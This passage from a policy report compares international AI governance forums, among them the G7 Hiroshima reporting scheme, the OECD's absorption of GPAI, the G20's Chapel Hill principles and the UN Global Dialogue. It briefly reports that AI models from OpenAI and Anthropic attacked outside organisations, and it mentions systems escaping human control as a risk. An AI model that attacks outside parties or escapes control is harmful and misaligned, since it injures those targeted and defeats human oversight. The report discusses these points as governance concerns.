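The American counterpart is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Its founding declaration is not binding. Ten new partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined at the June 2026 summit in Washington, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement there supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The State Department expects to fund three projects, each worth between $1 million and $50 million, beginning with a system to track and speed up shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports. Several participants in the July discussion nevertheless wondered what members would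 get from Pax Silica, since it had no public roadmap.

Pax Silica and WAICO share few subjects beyond access to technology, so they hardly duplicate each other, but they compete for members and influence. Kazakhstan joined both within three weeks and also has a seat on the AI for Good commission. China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, though nothing suggests that the US is considering it. Several participants in the Brookings discussion worried that the two groups together would encourage governments to see AI governance as a choice between two camps.

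### One central body or several forums?

The AI forums form what political scientists call a *regime complex*, several overlapping institutions that govern one subject with none of them in charge. The arguments for having a single central body instead concern cost, coherence and *forum shopping*, the practice of taking an issue to whichever forum suits you best.

A central body would save money only if the other meetings stopped. It would need one staff, one set of meetings and one delegation from each country, and the Geneva week shows why a small ministry would want that. But G7 leaders would still meet for other reasons and discuss AI while they were there, so a new body could easily add to the number of meetings.

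Coherence is a better argument. The advisory body warned that gaps in coordination could split the world into "disconnected and incompatible" systems of AI governance. Oweke expects the same result without a credible central mechanism, as states compete to spread their own rules and more than eighty countries pursue AI strategies or laws with different aims. The standards bodies show that the danger is real, but the remedy may not have to be a single institution. New York and California, for example, have coordinated their definitions of AI incidents without one.

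Governments already do plenty of forum shopping. The United States gathered support for its pro-growth statement in Washington ten days before the Global Dialogue, where it would have had to persuade 193 countries. China held the WAICO signing nine days after the Dialogue closed. The existence of a UN forum open to every country did not deter either government. A central body could prevent this only if governments agreed to stop using other forums, and those with the most alternatives have the least reason to agree.

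Weaker countries also look for the forum that suits them best, sometimes with good cause. Developing countries that resent the OECD's tax rules are now pursuing a tax convention at the UN, which they could not do if the OECD were the only forum for tax.

Critics of centralisation worry about speed. Britain announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023 and held it less than five months later. WAICO took a year from proposal to signature. The UN advisory body recommended a policy dialogue in September 2024, and the Global Dialogue first met 22 months later. The comparison is a little unfair, because Britain only had to send out invitations while the UN had to satisfy its whole membership. But the delay still matters because AI is advancing quickly. The UN's own Scientific Panel reported that AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would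 have doubled at least three times between the recommendation and the first session.

Another worry is capture, where the strongest participants steer a body to serve their own interests. The Scientific Panel's figures show how uneven the field is, with the United States holding about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A country or company would need to win influence only once in a central body. Having several forums makes capture harder, but it also favours governments and companies that can afford to send people to all of them. The summits have some crude protection because each host can shape one summit but not the next.

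Overlap also provides a backup when one forum fails. If the summits had been the only forum in February 2025, the American and British refusals to sign the Paris declaration would have left AI governance without a working forum, but others kept going. Several forums can still neglect the same subject at once, as seems to have happened with the Seoul thresholds.

The main obstacle to a central AI body is political. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that neither leading power can currently accept enforceable agreements. The United States sees no reason to bind its AI industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and China cannot let outsiders inspect confidential models and training methods. A central body founded now would therefore have to work without enforcement, much as the existing forums do.

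Even the UN's advisers proposed coordination rather than a powerful central authority. Their plan combined a scientific panel and a policy dialogue with a small AI office in the UN Secretariat that would act as "glue" between initiatives. One speaker in the Brookings discussion likewise compared the UN's most plausible role to that of an orchestra's conductor, who coordinates the players without replacing them. Coordination would suit the harmful overlaps, because forums can agree on shared definitions and a single company report without merging. Absorbing the summits into the G7 or the OECD would leave WAICO and Pax Silica in place and move the discussion to a forum without China.

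## Could the G7 and the OECD take over the summits' work?

The G7 and the OECD already do some of the work that governments began at Bletchley. The G7 has a code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI, and the OECD collects yearly reports on it. The OECD also absorbed GPAI, an international AI forum, in 2024. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so these arrangements would have to work very well to justify moving the summits' work there.

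### The Hiroshima AI Process, from code to questionnaire

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process during its 2023 G7 presidency. The G7 governments agreed on guiding principles and on a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The code lists 11 actions in areas such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. Adoption is voluntary, and at first it was hard to tell which companies followed the code.

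In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way of monitoring the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer, and *News & Updates*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, dates the G7's final version to December. The questionnaire opened to companies at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, so the G7 used a summit to launch a scheme that might replace part of the summits' work.

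In the questionnaire, companies describe how they identify and manage risks, secure their systems, inform the public, assign responsibility internally and label AI-made content. They also report on their safety research and on projects that serve wider social goals.

OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires each reporting company to answer every question, attest that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and report again within 12 months. OECD staff check that the company comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that no answer is missing and that the links work. They then publish the report in full without assessing its substance.

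The OECD can remove a company from its list for reporting late, giving inaccurate information or acting contrary to its own report. OECD staff do not examine the substance of the reports, so inaccuracies would probably come to light only if a journalist, researcher or employee found them. The OECD also warns that listing a company does not mean endorsing it or certifying that it complies with the code.

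### Who has reported

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026, submitted by about 45 organisations in total. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, Google and Amazon reported in 2025, and the Canadian developer Cohere first reported in 2026. The register also includes a Korean preparatory school and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris.

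Some important companies are missing from the register. Meta and the French developer Mistral AI do not appear by name, although both belonged to the task force that helped the OECD design the framework, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. No Chinese company appears either. At least nine organisations from the 2025 round, including Amazon, had not reported again by the end of November 2026, although more than 12 months had passed.

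The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* analysed the first 20 reports in 2025. It found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they add safeguards. Larger firms had more advanced methods for evaluating risks to society as a whole. Several participants said that filling in the questionnaire had improved communication between their engineers, lawyers and executives. A company could get this benefit without publishing anything.

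The reports were hard to compare because the organisations were so different and the questions so open. Participants strongly opposed any ranking, arguing that it would penalise honesty and deter others from taking part. They may be right about the incentives, since a company that admits to a weakness would look worse than one that hides it. But if nobody checks or compares the answers, the public cannot tell which companies manage the risks well.

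### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched a revised framework on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. According to the OECD (2026), the new questionnaire is shorter and gives model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems built by others) the questions that fit their roles. It also covers agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and lets organisations refer to tools in the OECD's public catalogue.

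These changes address the complaint about comparability, because model developers and schools no longer report in the same format. They also widen the scheme well beyond the companies that prompted it. The OECD's (2026) press release describes extending the framework's reach "beyond large model developers" and particularly emphasizes small and medium-sized firms. The summits' agenda widened similarly after Bletchley, and in both cases the number of participants has grown faster than the information about the most capable systems.

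More than 50 organisations pledged in May to report under the new version. About 20 of them had done so by the end of November. Mistral AI, Amazon and SoftBank were among those that had not. Anthropic, which was not on the list of pledges, also reported. The OECD had asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but submissions remain open, so some of the missing reports may just be late.

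Participation in the scheme seems to depend heavily on a government willing to recruit companies at home. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and the OECD launched the new version in Paris. Japan, which founded the process, provided nine of the 25 reports in 2025 and eight of the 35 in 2026. The United States, whose companies matter most to the scheme, takes over the presidency in 2027.

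### The Friends Group

Japan created the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 so that governments outside the G7 could support the process. It began with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members, according to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. By March 2026 it had 66 members, and 38 organisations had joined a parallel Partners' Community, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Kenya, Nigeria, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates belong to the Friends Group.

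The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group has met twice in person, both times in Tokyo. At the second meeting, its members adopted an action plan for work "on a voluntary basis" (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Membership has grown quickly and includes many governments outside the G7. But the G7 settled the principles and the code before the group existed, so these governments have signed up to rules they did not write.

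### How the questions compare with the Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul resemble the G7's code, but the two schemes differ on the most serious risks.

| Subject | Hiroshima questionnaire | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing systems and assessing risks | Company describes its methods | Company promises to do it |
| Protecting the system from theft and intrusion | Covered | Covered |
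| Labelling AI-made content | Covered | Covered as a supporting practice |
| Setting a level of risk the company will not accept | Not required, though some companies report thresholds | Required |
| Halting development or release if safeguards cannot keep the risk below that level | Not required | Required |
| Timing | A report every 12 months | A published safety plan, due before the Paris summit |
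| Companies | Any AI developer or user in an eligible jurisdiction | 16 frontier developers at first, including a Chinese one |
| Checks | OECD checks that the answers are complete | No official body checks |

The Hiroshima code warns in general terms against building systems with unacceptable risks, but a company can answer every question in the scheme's reporting form without naming a point at which it would stop. Under the Seoul commitments, a company has to define that point in advance and explain what it will do on reaching it. If it releases the system anyway, outsiders can show that it broke a promise. A company with weak safeguards can meet the Hiroshima reporting rules by describing those safeguards accurately.

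The Hiroshima scheme is better organised, however, with a fixed place to publish, a yearly deadline and staff who notice when an answer is missing. The Seoul commitments had one deadline and no staff to enforce it. In principle, the two schemes could be joined fairly easily if the OECD added questions about risk thresholds and the conditions for halting a project. Companies that have already published safety plans would have little extra work.

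The difficulty is political. G7 governments would have to ask for the new questions, and the OECD would have to accept reports from Chinese signatories or leave them out. The scheme's latest revision moved towards simpler questions for smaller firms, and companies that helped design the framework would probably resist questions that constrain them. Someone would also have to judge the answers in a combined report, which the OECD has chosen not to do. Otherwise the promises would be reduced to companies' descriptions of what they do, which would matter if the summits stopped holding companies to account.

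### What happened at Évian

The G7 leaders' summit in June 2026 was a good test of the G7's interest in this work. At a working lunch with AI executives, the leaders discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure, according to Brookings. The invitation was unprecedented for the G7, and it showed that the group can bring the companies that build advanced AI to its leaders when the host wants them there. But attending one lunch doesn't entitle the executives to a place at the next summit, and later presidencies may prefer to invite others.

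The leaders adopted nine declarations, and Brookings reports that none of them mentioned the Hiroshima AI Process. Version 2.0 had been launched alongside their ministers' meeting less than three weeks earlier. A year before, the leaders' statement on AI and prosperity had based part of a plan for AI adoption on the process, according to a timeline in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. CAIDP is a campaign group that belongs to the Partners' Community, so it has reason to notice such references.

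The work continued despite the omission. The OECD published 31 of the year's 35 reports on a single day in October, nearly four months after Évian. A technical scheme with permanent staff can evidently continue without heads of government mentioning it. But the omission shows that the leaders do not feel obliged to take up the subject each year, even when their own officials have just revised the scheme. If governments moved the summits into the G7, reporting would probably continue while presidents and prime ministers took up the subject only in some years.

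At Évian, the G7 agreed on a fairly specific declaration on children. It called for AI systems suited to a user's age, safety measures built in from the start, and joint action against AI-generated child abuse material. The leaders also wanted advanced economies to share a common framework instead of having separate national rules. These governments can still write detailed texts about AI together, but in 2026 they chose to do so about harms that voters already see.

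### GPAI, the one merger so far

GPAI grew out of a much more ambitious plan by Canada and France for an International Panel on AI, modelled on the UN panel that assesses climate science for governments. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) reports that every G7 member except the United States backed the proposal at the Biarritz summit. The United States joined in 2020, partly to shape the project and partly to build a coalition to isolate China. The first Trump administration also insisted on a new name because it disliked the association with the climate panel. GPAI started that year with 15 members and a secretariat hosted by the OECD.

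The arrangement worked badly. Centres in Montreal and Paris ran the expert groups, so other members felt that the two founders controlled the content of the work. Governments found it nearly impossible to fund another government's centre. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind, so the budget was uncertain and staff often left. Experts thought they were there to recommend policy, while the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy elsewhere. The article's explanation is persuasive, but it argues for the OECD throughout and dates from two months after the merger, too early to know whether the merger had fixed these problems.

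The immediate reason for the merger was that the agreement between Canada, France and the OECD on hosting the secretariat was due to end in December 2023, and talks on a new one failed. According to the concept note that GPAI (2024) prepared for its ministers, members extended the old arrangement by six months, and an initial group of 18 met five times to discuss the future. They narrowed the choice to keeping the structure with a secretariat outside the OECD, or forming a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. GPAI's Executive Council chose the partnership in March 2024 and approved the details on 26 June. Ministers had two days to object in writing, and silence counted as consent.

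*Members.* The merger brought together 44 countries. According to Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge* (2024), six of them were new to the OECD's AI work: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. All members take part as equals and decide by consensus. Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined since, and in 2026 the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* listed 46 countries and the European Union.

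GPAI's experts joined the OECD's own network, which had been working in parallel on subjects such as risk, computing power and AI incidents. The combined community now has over 500 specialists. Its working group chairs may speak in the Plenary, the main body of government delegates, but only governments make decisions.

The founders lost control of the main programme, but their centres in Montreal and Paris continue, as does a third in Tokyo. The centres' own governments still pay for them. The centres can run projects outside the agreed programme under a separate GPAI-affiliated label, after giving members three weeks to comment.

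GPAI, which merged into the OECD, has replaced its yearly summit with a meeting of ministers called the Council. The chairing country normally pays for it. In February 2026 the Council met in New Delhi alongside the AI Impact Summit, with Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs (GPAI, 2026). GPAI now relies at least partly on the AI summits to bring its ministers together, and it would lose a convenient occasion for them to meet if governments ended the series.

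### What the merger saved and what it cost

One secretariat has replaced two, and a separate funding agreement is no longer needed. OECD members pay for most of the work through the organisation's ordinary budget, and other members pay €20,000 a year. The concept note compares this with existing contributions of €54,000 but does not make clear whether each country paid that amount, so the saving per member is uncertain. The centres' costs did not change, and the host still pays for ministers' meetings.

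The merger also means that GPAI no longer has to renegotiate its home every few years, and its members can draw on staff who already write the OECD's AI definitions and track national policies. Full membership in an OECD programme was a considerable gain for countries such as India, Brazil and Senegal, which do not belong to the OECD. The concept note allowed their citizens to apply for jobs in the secretariat.

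The merger's political downside is harder to measure. Science|Business described GPAI after the merger as "just another programme at the OECD", though one in which outsiders have a say. Canada and France had wanted an independent institution with a worldwide role in shaping AI, but GPAI became a working partnership whose current projects include databases, a policy toolkit, the Hiroshima questionnaire and studies of AI in agriculture. Most of these look useful, but none gives heads of government a reason to attend.

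GPAI's merger with the OECD has not yet brought in many poorer countries. Officials said in 2024 that they would seek low- and middle-income members, with a focus on Africa. Two years later, only two more countries had joined, both rich, and Senegal was still the only African member. GPAI had nearly doubled its membership in the four years before the merger. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the merger brought in all the OECD members that had stayed out of GPAI, which had been the easiest countries to recruit. But there is little sign that a lower fee was enough to attract poorer countries.

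GPAI's ministers, who had agreed to the merger, declared it a success in New Delhi, but there is little independent evidence about the quality of GPAI's work since 2024. The documents do show that the merger preserved the staff, the experts and most of the membership at a modest price, which is a good result for a forum that was about to lose its host.

The AI summits would be much harder to merge in this way. All but six of GPAI's members already took part in the OECD's AI work, and their ministers could approve the merger by written procedure. About 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit, more than twice GPAI's present membership. The summits also have no expiring contract to force a decision, and they have no list of members, so a merger could not be approved by treating silence as consent.

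### The OECD as staff for other forums

The OECD's most realistic contribution to the summits may be the kind of staff work it already does for others. It runs the G7's questionnaire and GPAI's secretariat. At the New Delhi summit, its staff and the Japanese government hosted a session on the Hiroshima framework with the Indian company Infosys (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, 2026). GPAI also planned to contribute open-source tools to the summit's Trusted AI Commons, one of India's deliverables.

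The OECD could lend staff to the summits in the same way, for example to publish a yearly list of summit promises with the evidence for each. Governments would save the cost of setting up an office. The 2024 Brookings article estimates that a new international body needs at least $5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years, which is roughly what Switzerland expects to spend on a single summit.

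OECD procedure would slow the summits' work. To publish a GPAI paper, the secretariat drafts an outline, shows it to a steering group and takes it to the Plenary, then writes the full text and returns to the Plenary for approval. Delegates receive documents three weeks before a meeting, and the Plenary only has to meet twice a year, though members can also approve texts in writing. One determined government can hold up a publication. These rules suit a study of AI in farming better than a warning about a new model, so a summit team at the OECD would need permission to publish factual records without line-by-line approval.

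### How the two organisations do on the five tests

Of the two leading AI powers, only the United States belongs to the G7, the OECD and GPAI. China could in principle apply to join GPAI, but every member would have to agree. Applicants must endorse the OECD's AI principles and show a commitment to responsible AI "grounded in human rights". The admission of Saudi Arabia suggests that members interpret the human rights condition generously. Still, it is difficult to imagine Washington approving a Chinese application to a body that it joined partly to isolate China. OECD officials declined to discuss the possibility in 2024.

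Companies have a reasonable place in both organisations. Business representatives can speak in GPAI's Plenary without a vote, as can trade unions and civil society groups. This is close to the observer status that Velasco and colleagues proposed for the summits. The leading American developers also take part in the Hiroshima reporting. But neither organisation has produced a set of promises as demanding as those made at Seoul.

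Advanced AI has a less secure place on the G7 and OECD agendas. The code and the first questionnaire were about advanced AI, but version 2.0 of the questionnaire is for the whole AI industry, and GPAI's programme covers AI policy in general. Velasco and colleagues noted in early 2025 that work on advanced AI at the summits had pushed companies to give their internal safety teams more weight. A questionnaire that also suits a transport operator is unlikely to have the same effect on a frontier laboratory. The G7 could make advanced AI a standing item for leaders, but the Évian summit is a reason not to assume that it will.

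The G7 and the OECD are clearly better at follow-up than the summits. The G7 meets every year, GPAI's steering group can meet monthly, and the OECD has staff to send reminders. Even so, some organisations on the register have reports that are more than a year old. Under the OECD's rules, annual reporting is compulsory for participants, but its May announcement only invited them to update their reports each year. A permanent office can enforce such rules only if governments want it to.

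Countries outside the rich world are unlikely to accept what the G7 and OECD produce as their own. The Friends Group and GPAI give some of them a role, and GPAI gives them a larger one because its members have equal votes. But only one African country has a vote in GPAI, and many developing countries already resent OECD tax rules. Giving the summits' work to the OECD would confirm their suspicion that rich countries intend to write the AI rules too.

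### Is a like-minded group faster?

Supporters of the G7 and the OECD respond to China's absence by arguing that governments with similar values can agree quickly and others can join later, whereas insisting on China's presence from the start would give Beijing a veto and weaken the text for everyone. The 2024 Brookings article makes this case using the example of the OECD's AI principles, which grew out of discussions at G7 meetings in 2016 and 2017. By 2019, 44 countries had adopted them, and the G20 then based its own principles on them.

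The summits' record offers some support for this. At Seoul, ministers agreed on the series' most detailed text about frontier risks, and China did not sign it. The G7 also settled the Hiroshima principles and code within a single presidency, which is quick for diplomacy.

The rest of the G7's timetable is less impressive. The first company reports appeared in April 2025, about a year and a half after the G7 agreed on the Hiroshima code. At the summits, companies first met at Bletchley, signed commitments at Seoul about six months later, and then had nine months to publish safety plans. Velasco and colleagues note that the signatories came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China. The Seoul commitments were also more demanding than the Hiroshima code.

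These governments also sometimes disagree about AI. The United States refused to join the proposed panel in 2019, and both it and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, which other G7 members signed. China was not the obstacle on either occasion. GPAI's members argued for years about whether it should make recommendations. The G7 and the OECD decide by consensus, so one large member that loses interest can stop them. In the G7, the United States is the member whose companies and computing power matter most.

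The argument is strongest for tasks where the participants mainly need common forms and definitions. A small group can design a questionnaire, test it and invite others to use it, as the OECD has done. The argument is weak for dangers that a state or company outside the group can create. A rule that only the G7 countries followed would not prevent a Chinese developer from releasing a system that gave real help to someone making a biological weapon. The group could still offer its rule to China through the G20, as happened with the 2019 principles.

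## Could the G20 take over the summits' work?

The G20 includes countries that the G7 and the OECD lack, most importantly China, India and Brazil. Its members produce about 85% of the world's economic output, according to Australia's foreign ministry, and their leaders have met every year since 2008. The presidency rotates among members, so the G20 doesn't rely on countries volunteering to host, as the AI summits do. A G20 agreement on advanced AI would cover nearly all the companies that build it.

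### The case for a transfer in 2027

The order of G20 presidencies makes a takeover more attractive. At Johannesburg in November 2025, leaders confirmed that Britain would succeed the United States as president in 2027 and that South Korea would succeed Britain in 2028 (Son, 2025, *South Korea to host G20 in 2028*). Britain held the first AI summit and ran the second with South Korea, at which ministers promised to define risk thresholds. The G20, like the summits, has a troika, as the Heinrich Böll Foundation explains, and Britain and South Korea will hold two of its three places in both 2027 and 2028.

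The G20 could take over the summits' work on advanced AI without a treaty or a new organisation. Switzerland and the Emirates would announce the move at Geneva in June 2027. Britain, as G20 president, would have officials draft the overdue thresholds, and leaders would consider them in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. South Korea would check progress in 2028. The Emirates would either cancel their own summit that year or limit it to investment and the uses of AI.

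However, Britain and South Korea would both have to want it. Both countries have changed government since the Seoul summit, and Britain later rejected the Paris declaration. The early signs of their G20 plans concern economics. An official told Reuters that debt and international finance would probably be one of Britain's priorities (*US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit*, 2026). The Korea Times (2025) reported that President Lee Jae Myung wants South Korea to strengthen the G20 as the main forum for "international economic cooperation". Neither statement rules out work on advanced AI, but Britain would be adding a second difficult subject to its agenda, alongside debt and international finance.

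The plan also might not last past 2028. The G20 Research Group's *G20 Summits* lists no host after South Korea, and the 2029 presidency could drop whatever Britain and South Korea had started.

### A new agenda every year

A 2019 statement by G20 ministers, archived by the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, describes the forum's early work on digital technology. Later ministerial texts and press reports cover its work since then.

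| Year | Presidency | Digital technology and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | China | First broad discussion of the digital economy |
| 2017 | Germany | First meeting of digital ministers, and a roadmap |
| 2018 | Argentina | Digital government, infrastructure, the gender gap in access |
| 2019 | Japan | The G20 AI Principles, based on the OECD's |
| 2024 | Brazil | AI for inclusive development and reducing inequality |
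| 2025 | South Africa | A task force on AI |
| 2026 | United States | AI skills, AI in public services, lighter regulation |

The AI Principles of 2019 are the most durable item on the list. American officials drafted the 2026 agenda with very different priorities from Japan's, but ministers still acknowledged the principles in their main statement and in a text on AI skills (also in the G20 Research Group archive). A G20 agreement can therefore outlast the presidency that produced it. But the principles apply to AI in general and predate the systems that led Britain to call the Bletchley summit, and ministers added nothing on the most capable models in 2026.

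Almost everything else on the list changed with the host. In 2024, under Brazil's presidency, ministers treated AI as a means of reducing inequality, according to their declaration (G20, 2024). The Carnegie Endowment's *The G20 Agenda Is Shifting from the Global South to America First* (2025) describes how four emerging economies in a row, including Brazil, used the presidency to set an unprecedented agenda. The United States then replaced that agenda. The AI summits' agendas also changed with the host.

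### The boycott and the American presidency

The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit, citing the discredited claim that South Africa persecutes its white Afrikaner minority, according to The National's *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (2026). Sidiropoulos (2025) writes in *The U.S. G20 Presidency* that the boycott overshadowed the host's agenda of global cooperation. The remaining members still adopted a leaders' declaration on the first day. This showed that the G20 can carry on without its largest economy, but an AI agreement reached that way would have lacked US endorsement, as the Paris declaration did.

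South Africa then lost its place for a year. NE Global's *Washington takes the reins of the G20 for 2026* (2025) does not list it among the members at the first preparatory meeting of the American presidency, and Washington did not invite it to the 2026 leaders' summit. A G20 presidency can evidently keep out even a full member, so who attends depends partly on the host.

American officials also reduced 16 working groups to four tracks, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, and dropped the large plans on climate finance and inequality. They kept AI as one of three main themes, alongside deregulation and energy. This is good evidence that the G20 will keep discussing AI under very different governments, but weaker evidence that leaders will discuss the dangers of the most capable systems.

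### What the ministers agreed at Chapel Hill

The best test came on 1–2 September 2026, when the United States hosted the G20's innovation ministers at Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Beforehand, a White House official told Reuters that Washington would press members not to create new institutions for governing AI (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

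All the members agreed on a joint statement and on the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ministers said they would aim to apply each sector's existing rules to new technology, limit new regulation to problems that existing law cannot handle, and consider what societies lose when they adopt a technology late. They supported international cooperation as long as it is voluntary, and said governments should make their own policies and preserve their sovereignty "while allowing for engagement in international discussions".

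The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), based on Bloomberg's reporting, and InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) ("G20 consensus on an American framework for more flexible AI rules") both reported that, under the principles, members should avoid new regulatory bodies. The published principles contain no such line. Negotiators may have removed it, or reporters may have repeated the American request. Either way, ministers did not rule out a new body, so a later presidency could still propose one.

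Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, called consensus in the G20 "no small feat" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Some countries require AI developers to have authors' consent, while others allow exceptions. Ministers reached consensus on copyright by mentioning both approaches and leaving the question to each country's own legal process (G20, 2026). Agreeing on risk thresholds would be harder, because leaving them to each country would let developers work under the loosest one.

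The ministers did not mention frontier AI in their statement, and they used the word "safety" only once, in a passage about comparing product data between countries. They affirmed that consumers would choose the best AI models through free competition. At Bletchley, by contrast, several governments and developers had agreed that governments should test new models before release.

The participants at Chapel Hill almost certainly knew about the risks. According to InfoCom, models built by OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked outside organisations not long before the meeting. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, raised these attacks at the meeting and called for close international coordination. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis spoke of the need for international standards and oversight. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed and urged governments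 to regulate actual harm instead of hypothetical risks.

Fifteen of the G20's 19 member countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which included a warning of catastrophic harm. Three years later, many of the same governments agreed on two texts without such a warning. The host's choice of subject and the change of government in Washington help explain the difference. The need for consensus does not, since the Bletchley signatories also had to agree on every word.

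### Miami

G20 leaders are due to meet on 14–15 December 2026 at President Trump's golf resort in Miami. InfoCom expects them to consider the Carolina Principles for formal adoption. The wider declaration is less certain. On 4 December a Russian ambassador, Berdyev, said there were disagreements over some sections of the draft, according to RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026, "There are disagreements over the G20 declaration, the Foreign Ministry noted").

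If the G20 adopted a text that treats AI rules as a national matter, moving the summits' work there would be harder, though not impossible. The G20 cannot compel anyone, but Stan argues that governments cite its agreed language when they make rules at home. Britain would start its presidency with that text already signed by every leader present. Anyone proposing common thresholds would probably have to rely on its clause about international discussions.

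A White House official told The National that Washington had invited none of the heads of the international organisations, because they are not G20 members. This leaves out the OECD, even though the G20 relies on its staff. Britain has privately indicated that it will invite the heads of the IMF and the World Bank to Manchester, so the exclusion may last only a year.

The G20 summit in Miami may matter for AI mainly as a chance for Trump and Xi Jinping to meet. In July, sources told Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, that Washington had hollowed out the agenda and saw the summit as a setting for talks between the two presidents. In November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If the two countries negotiate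 limits on advanced AI, their leaders could meet each year at the G20, but the other members would have no part in the agreement.

### A better table with the same flaws

The G20's main advantage is that both leading AI powers are members, and both backed the Chapel Hill texts. Attendance is less reliable. The American boycott grew out of a dispute unrelated to AI, and Russia's presence at two ministers' meetings in 2026 angered European members. Such quarrels could interrupt work on advanced AI. The G20 presidency also rotates, and in some years it falls to one of the two AI rivals. Velasco and colleagues proposed that the leading AI countries vote on competing bids to host the summits, which would at least let them choose a host that both rivals accept.

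Companies have no settled place in the G20. Business usually sends its recommendations through a side group, the B20, while ministers negotiate among themselves. At Chapel Hill, though, American officials interviewed the heads of several AI companies on stage, along with a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Dünya's *G20 üyelerinden inovasyon için ortak bildiri* ("Joint statement on innovation from G20 members"). The company partnerships at the meeting covered AI skills training, and the executives did not sign anything like the Seoul commitments. Britain could invite the same companies to Manchester and ask for more, but South Korea would have to choose to do so again in 2028.

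The G20 meets reliably. Since 2023, its leaders' summits have been twelve to fourteen months apart, and Manchester will follow Miami by less than a year, while the gaps between AI summits have been growing. But the G20 has no permanent staff to keep a record of what governments promised. The Chapel Hill ministers mostly wrote that they "aim to" or "seek to" do things, and they set no deadlines. A British presidency could ask the OECD for a progress report, but a later host could leave it off the agenda.

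Countries outside the G20 would probably accept its decisions more readily than the G7's. Roughly 96 of the UN's 193 members have their own seat in the G20 or are represented by the EU or the African Union. Few countries in the Caribbean, the Pacific or Central Asia have either. A regional seat is also weak representation, since one African Union delegation speaks for more than fifty governments. South Africa was the only African country with its own seat until it was excluded.

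Moving the summits into the G20 would end their dependence on volunteer hosts, but each host could still change the subject, which is the more damaging weakness. Disagreement would also be harder to work around. A summit host can publish a declaration without the governments that refuse to sign, as South Korea did without China and France did without the United States. In the G20, one member can hold up the whole text, including the parts on trade and debt, so a presidency has good reason to drop an AI proposal that one large member dislikes.

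A smaller transfer looks more realistic. Stan reports that the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system for the G20, told finance ministers in 2026 that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. That warning falls within the G20's oldest area of work and fits Britain's interest in finance. In Manchester, leaders could ask the Board to report regularly on attacks that use advanced AI and on how banks should defend against them. The G20 would then take on a useful part of the cybersecurity work that governments began at Bletchley. Biological weapons and systems that escape human control would still need another forum.

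## Could the UN Global Dialogue replace the summits?

Every UN member state can attend the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, so no government could cite exclusion as a reason to reject its results. The Dialogue also has its own scientific panel. But the governments that created it gave it two days a year and no authority to adopt rules. For it to take over the summits' work, governments would have to strengthen its mandate as well as end the summits.

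### How the Dialogue works

In September 2024, UN member states decided to create the dialogue and the panel as part of the Global Digital Compact, their agreement on digital technology. They took almost a year to settle the details, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

The Assembly convenes the Dialogue once a year for up to two days, alongside another UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. For each session, the Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. Governments do not negotiate the summary, so the co-chairs can include ideas that some delegations dislike, but the session ends without commitments from governments.

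The resolution lists seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- help for countries that lack skills, computing power or access
- the social, economic, cultural and technical effects of AI
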